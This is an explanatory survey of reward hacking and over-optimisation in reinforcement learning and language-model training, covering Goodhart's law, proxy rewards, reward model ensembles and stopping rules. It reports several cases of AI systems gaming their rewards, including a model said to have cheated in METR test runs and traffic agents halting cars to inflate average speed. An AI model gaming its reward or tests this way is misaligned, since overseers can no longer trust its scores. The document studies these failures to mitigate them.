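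Variety alone isn't a reliable sign that a model will improve on new problems either. In the same experiments, Llama's responses to maths problems were more varied than Qwen's, but Llama improved less on new problems. Many of its correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them. When Rahman and colleagues counted only responses with sound reasoning, Llama's advantage in variety disappeared.

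### Training on pass@k or pass^k

Developers who know which kind of success they need could use pass@k or pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, as the training goal. If p is the success rate on a question, the benefit of a small increase in p is:

for pass@k: k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

for pass^k: k × p^(k − 1)

pass@k therefore directs training towards questions the model rarely solves, and pass^k towards those it almost always solves. The table shows how much each measure rises when the success rate on one question increases by 10 points.

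| Success rate | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 20% | +0.10 | +0.26 | Almost nothing |
| From 80% to 90% | +0.10 | Almost nothing | +0.26 |

Training on either pass^8 or pass@8 can lower average success. A model that always solves 70% of the questions and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 0.70, compared with 0.43 for one that solves every question 90% of the time. Training on pass^8 would therefore favour the first model, although its average is 20 points lower. Under pass@8, a model that solves every question half the time scores 0.996, compared with 0.90 for one that always solves 90% of the questions and never solves the rest. Training on pass@8 would favour the model that succeeds half the time, although its average is 40 points lower. These are extreme cases, and a model that improves on every question raises its average as well as its pass^8 and pass@8.

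pass^k is also a poor reward for a model that is still learning. At a success rate of 30%, only about one group of eight in 15,000 consists entirely of correct responses. If training paid only for such groups, it would almost never pay anything.

### Agreement between differently worded prompts

Consistency can also mean that irrelevant changes to a prompt don't affect the response. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, applies this to prompts that flatter the model, suggest an answer or disguise a harmful request. Training teaches the model to respond as it would to the same prompt without the added text.

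The paper compares two methods, one that matches the model's outputs and one that matches its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Matching outputs gave stronger protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Matching activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests.

Unlike a vote, this training uses the designers' knowledge that the added text should make no difference. It can stop a user's opinion from changing a correct answer, but if the model's answer to the plain prompt is wrong, the training makes that answer harder to change.

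Rewarding agreement between rewordings doesn't prevent collapse by itself. Co-Reward, a method described by He and colleagues, combines the majority vote on a question with the vote on a reworded version. A model that always answers 1 still gets the full reward. Always answering 1 would fail if some of the new versions had different correct answers, for example because they used different numbers.

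Agreement between samples is evidence of correctness as long as the model's errors vary and training hasn't rewarded agreement. Once training does reward it, the model needs a check that it can't pass just by repeating itself. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check the answers, so a common wrong answer can lose the majority vote.

A model's own checks can also work when checking is much easier than solving. He et al. trained models on a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value, and had each model judge whether its own expressions were correct. Around step 200, the judgements became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising.

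## When does harder optimisation make a composite score worse, and what limits the damage?

Harder optimisation does harm once an agent can raise its score more easily by exploiting a flaw in the score than by doing its job better. Optimisation pressure increases when training lasts longer, when people choose from more candidates, or when the agent is more capable. Early gains in the score often reflect real improvement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines over-optimisation as the true objective first improving and then getting worse while the proxy score keeps rising. This differs from memorising the training data, because the proxy score really does improve.

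### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant identified in 2018. All four can affect a score that combines gain, worst loss and stability.

Regressional Goodhart comes from measurement error. Choosing the highest scorer selects for luck as well as skill, as with the best of 100 unskilled agents. The harm depends on how the luck is distributed. Suppose half of all agents have a true skill of 0 and half have 2, and one agent in a hundred, whatever its skill, also gets a lucky spike of 29 points. Agents that score at least 2 have an average skill of 1.98, but those that score at least 20 have an average skill of 1, no better than agents chosen at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the general case, where the measure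 is the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the effect is weak. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in the goal, the highest scores are associated with lower values of the goal. This is a good reason to limit how much a single spike can add to a score.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes an agent outside the range where the score was a good guide. Among ordinary agents, a high Sharpe ratio may well indicate skill. But an agent that alternately gains 0.09 and 0.11 has a ratio of 10, eight times the steady agent's, even though it earns only 1 point in ten episodes and the steady agent earns 18.

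Causal Goodhart occurs when a component is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may be correlated with quality because informative answers tend to be longer. Making answers longer doesn't make them more informative. Similarly, skilled agents may have small drawdowns because they avoid bad decisions, but forcing an agent's drawdown to be smaller doesn't improve its decisions. Stopping the spiky agent once its drawdown reaches 4 would end its run after the third episode, reducing its drawdown from 6 to 4 and its total from 20 to −4.

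In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately games the score, as when a fund manager sells crash insurance to produce a steady record. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats this as unlikely in the language models it tested, because they weren't capable enough, but warns that its results might not hold for later models. That warning now looks justified, since GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some of METR's test runs.

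More episodes reduce the first problem, since luck averages out. They don't help with the other three.

### Criteria left out of the score

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens to criteria left out of a proxy reward. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but a limited resource prevents these attributes from all rising together. The agent's reward depends on only some of the attributes.

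"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the optimisation converges, every attribute the score omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute the score includes.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, but reward only the first two because the others are harder to measure. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with low revenue and engagement:

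| | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and engagement, each | 1 | 5 | 7.07 |
| Diversity and well-being, each | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Proxy reward | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| True value | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

The true value rises at first because the system has too little revenue and engagement. By the end, the true value is lower than at the start, although the proxy has risen throughout.

The loss is limited here because the attributes stop at zero. Under the second theorem, it can grow without limit when an omitted attribute can fall far enough and any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can produce the second condition, because each further gain in a rewarded attribute is then worth less than what the agent gives up for it.

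A score that combines gain, worst loss and stability has the same weakness if the record contains no crash. Protection against crashes then costs money without raising the score, so training an agent on the score can lead it to drop the protection.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a true gain, but this is difficult because designers often don't know everything they have left out. The other is to update the proxy regularly so that it rewards the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. In the example, the proxy should reward revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5. At that point they matter equally, and the designers should stop. Updating guarantees improvement only if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

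### Why two rewards can almost always disagree

Adding the missing criteria helps, but it doesn't make a reward safe to optimise without limit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

proxy(A) < proxy(B) and true(A) > true(B)

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that, if all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, then for any two rewards a change of policy can raise one while lowering the other, unless one reward is the same for every policy or both rank all policies identically.

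In a simplified version of the argument, both rewards give the worst policy 0 and the best policy 1, but a third policy gets 0.6 under the proxy and 0.4 under the true reward. An agent that tosses a coin at the start to choose between the best and worst policies earns 0.5 on average under both rewards. The third policy therefore scores higher than this mixture under the proxy but lower under the true reward.

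A proxy reward that ranks policies correctly when they are deterministic can misrank them when they act randomly. Suppose a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot always cleans the same set of rooms, the proxy never reverses the true order of two policies. But if one policy always cleans only the attic, and another cleans the attic and the kitchen on 90% of days and nothing on the rest, the first scores higher on the proxy, by 1 to 0.9, although the second is truly better, by 1.8 to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that differ in their behaviour, some useful proxy exists that can't be hacked. Excluding policies with a low proxy reward isn't enough to guarantee this, because infinitely many others remain.

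The theorem shows that the two rewards can disagree, not that training will find a case where they do. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it takes into account even policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which training is unlikely to find.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) uses a less strict definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and maximising it counts as hacking only if the agent ends up with less true reward than the reference policy. The choice of definition affects how to read the experiments by Li and colleagues. If accuracy is the true reward and the untrained model is the reference, training the programming model on the summed reward counts as hacking, because its accuracy fell. Training the maths model that guessed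 in nine tokens does not, because it was still more accurate than the untrained model, although training on correctness alone worked far better.

### A rule for when to stop

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often over-optimisation happens in small simulated worlds, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. They generated pairs of true and proxy rewards and optimised the proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of the 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. That frequency depends on how they generated the rewards, so it doesn't indicate how common the problem is in real training.

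The explanation is geometric. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. The proxy and the true reward each increase steadily in one direction, and the angle θ between those directions measures how much the two rewards differ.

Suppose θ is 60° and both rewards increase by 1 per unit of distance in their own direction. While the agent moves straight in the proxy's direction, the true reward rises by cos 60°, or 0.5, per unit. When the agent reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn. If it turns 45° away from the true reward's direction, its path is now 105° from that direction. The proxy still rises by 0.71 per unit, but the true reward falls by 0.26.

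The designers don't know where the true reward's direction lies, only that it is within θ of the proxy's. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop training when the proxy is rising too slowly to rule out a fall in the true reward:

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's reward vector

In the example, the length is 1 and sin 60° is 0.87. The agent stops at the side because 0.71 is below 0.87. If the true reward's direction had been 60° to the other side of the proxy's, continuing would have raised the true reward by 0.97 per unit, so stopping can forgo a large gain. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

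The guarantee also requires a reliable upper limit on the angle θ, and it no longer holds if the designers set that limit too low. Estimating θ requires some way of measuring the true reward, such as expert judgement. Both the geometric result and the theorem of Skalse and colleagues apply to rewards that add up step by step. Neither directly covers a Sharpe ratio or a maximum drawdown, which depend on the whole record.

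### Sudden changes as agents improve

The rise and fall can be sudden. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulations: road traffic, COVID response, blood sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. They made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging the agents' neural networks.

| Flaw in the reward | Example | Rewards tested | True reward fell | Sudden change |
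|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighted | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrongly defined | Average speed instead of travel time | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Too narrow | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the traffic reward was average speed, small networks learned to merge onto a motorway with little disruption. Large networks stopped their cars before the junction, which let the traffic already on the motorway keep moving. Suppose ten cars drive at 25 metres per second while one waits. The average speed of all eleven is 22.7 metres per second. If the waiting car merged and all eleven slowed to 20, the average would be lower, even though every car would reach its destination.

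Most of the proxies were strongly correlated with the true reward, so checking the correlation beforehand would not have ruled out these failures. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller agent. Each of the three detectors in their main comparison performed close to chance on at least one task.

Some of the results depend on what counts as the true reward. In the blood sugar simulation, larger networks reduced health risks but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure for a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but a patient who cares more about health might prefer it. In Riverraid, the problem came from longer training with a misweighted reward, not from larger networks.

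More recent language models can also fail late and suddenly, as Qwen3-30B-A3B did with Li and colleagues' negative-answer reward. But the same model recovered when the extra reward was for brevity, so greater capability didn't always make things worse. Pan and colleagues' traffic results therefore show what can happen with larger models, but they don't establish a general rule.

### Several reward models instead of one

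In many language-model projects, the proxy is a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. A single reward model can overrate a bad answer, so some researchers use an ensemble of several and combine their scores cautiously.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean of five reward models with their minimum and with the mean minus a multiple of their variance. The last rule is a consistency score for judges instead of episodes. The invented scores below show how the rules differ:

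| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − ½ × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Bad, overrated by all | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean prefers the second answer to the good one, while the cautious rules reject it. All three rules put the last answer first.

Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained the smaller ones on its preferences. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement between people. To optimise, they generated up to 12,500 answers to a prompt and chose the one with the highest score. They saw no over-optimisation with the cautious rules. Compared with a single reward model, all three ensemble rules improved the final result by about 30%, or by about 75% when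 some preferences were reversed.

When the language model was trained with PPO instead, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably hurt performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on real human preferences and were less optimistic. They pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary data but scored the answers that optimisation produced differently. The differences were largest between reward models from different pretraining runs. When two of these were each used to choose the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more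 than half the time in both tasks where the researchers checked.

Ensembles worked better than single reward models, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs. But all members shared some errors. Models trained to write factual summaries wrote ones that were too short, models trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused set answer formats. Taking the minimum score doesn't help when every member scores an answer too high, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the minimum worked worse overall than using the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation.

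The two studies probably disagree partly because of their data. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the larger model's preferences were correct by definition, so the only errors in the labels were random. Real human preferences can contain systematic errors, which every reward model trained on them may learn.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the resources an ensemble needs by giving one reward model three output layers, which also worked better than a single output. Because the outputs share the rest of the network, they are more likely to make the same mistakes than separately pretrained models are.

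### Ceilings and diminishing returns

Designers can also stop paying for a component once it reaches a useful level. In the content recommendation example, a ceiling of 10 on the proxy would stop the system at its best point. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed such a constraint for language models in 2023, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model:

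1. Train several agents to maximise the reward model's score without any other restriction.
2. Compare that score with a better measure of quality, and find the point at which quality stops improving.
3. Set the lowest such point from the different runs as the target.
4. Train a new agent to stay as close as possible to the original model while reaching the target.

The last step uses a multiplier that adjusts during training to keep the agent from pursuing the proxy too far. The constraint Li and colleagues tested also used such a multiplier, but for a different purpose. The method depends on a good measure of quality in the second step. The right ceiling for one component can also change when the designers add another, because the two may compete.

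A gentler option is to make each further improvement worth less. Zihao Wang and colleagues proposed transforming rewards in this way in 2024. One suitable formula is the logarithm of the sigmoid function:

transformed reward = −ln(1 + e^(−r))

Raising r from −2 to 0 adds 1.43 to the transformed reward, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 0.11. An answer with rewards of 4 and −2 has the same plain sum as one with rewards of 1 and 1, but after the transformation the balanced answer scores higher (−0.63 versus −2.15). The manipulation-proof measure for fund managers uses the same principle, because its utility curve flattens as returns grow.

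Transforming the rewards doesn't help when they are only 0 or 1. It only replaces those two values with two others, and GRPO's normalisation removes the difference if both rewards use the same formula. That is why the smooth "and" function that Li and colleagues tested did no better than the plain sum, whereas gating did better.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) proposes giving a reward less weight when there is reason to doubt it. The method measures doubt by how much several estimates of an action's long-term value disagree, and how much annotators disagree about the action's reward. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in tests on simple grid worlds and simulated robots, which compared the method with nine other algorithms.

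The central assumption is that disagreement indicates how wrong the reward is:

expected error in the reward ≤ f(disagreement between estimates, disagreement between annotators)

Here f increases with both kinds of disagreement. The assumption fails when the value estimates and the annotators all make the same mistake. If an agent sells crash insurance and the training record contains no crash, the value estimates can all agree that the strategy is profitable, and so can annotators who see only that record. The method would then not discount the reward. It could also discount a good new strategy just because the estimates are based on little data about it.

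Singha simulated the annotators, so the experiments can't show whether disagreement between real people would be as useful a warning. Simulation is still a sensible first test because it lets researchers define the true reward and check when the agent departs from it.

### Measures kept out of training

The most direct way to detect over-optimisation is to track a measure the agent isn't trained on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using human judgements kept out of training, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks, because a high reward-model score is not enough.

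The held-out measure should have different weaknesses from the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work that used one reward model to guide a language model and another, trained on separate data, to check the results. The two scores diverged as the language model moved away from its starting point. But both reward models were built on the same pretraining data, so the check may have understated the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run tend to overrate the same answers, even when their scores differ in detail, so they also used a judge that had not been trained on the preference data. OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o had a similar weakness, since they relied partly on the same kind of user ratings as the new reward.

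A small held-out set can reveal a large decline in accuracy but not a small one. Shafayat and colleagues used a set of about 174 problems to decide when to stop training. At 50% accuracy, a single measurement on that many problems has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, so it could easily miss a 2-point decline.

Every decision based on a held-out measure also makes it less independent, because developers who keep the version that scores best on it select for luck and for any weakness in the measure. They can avoid this by keeping a second held-out set and using it only once, at the end.

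For an agent trained on gain, worst loss and stability, useful held-out tests include new random seeds, market periods missing from the training data, and simulated crashes. These tests can still miss a loss that nobody thought to simulate. Inspecting the agent's holdings can reveal such a risk before it causes a loss, as Foster and Young argued for fund managers.
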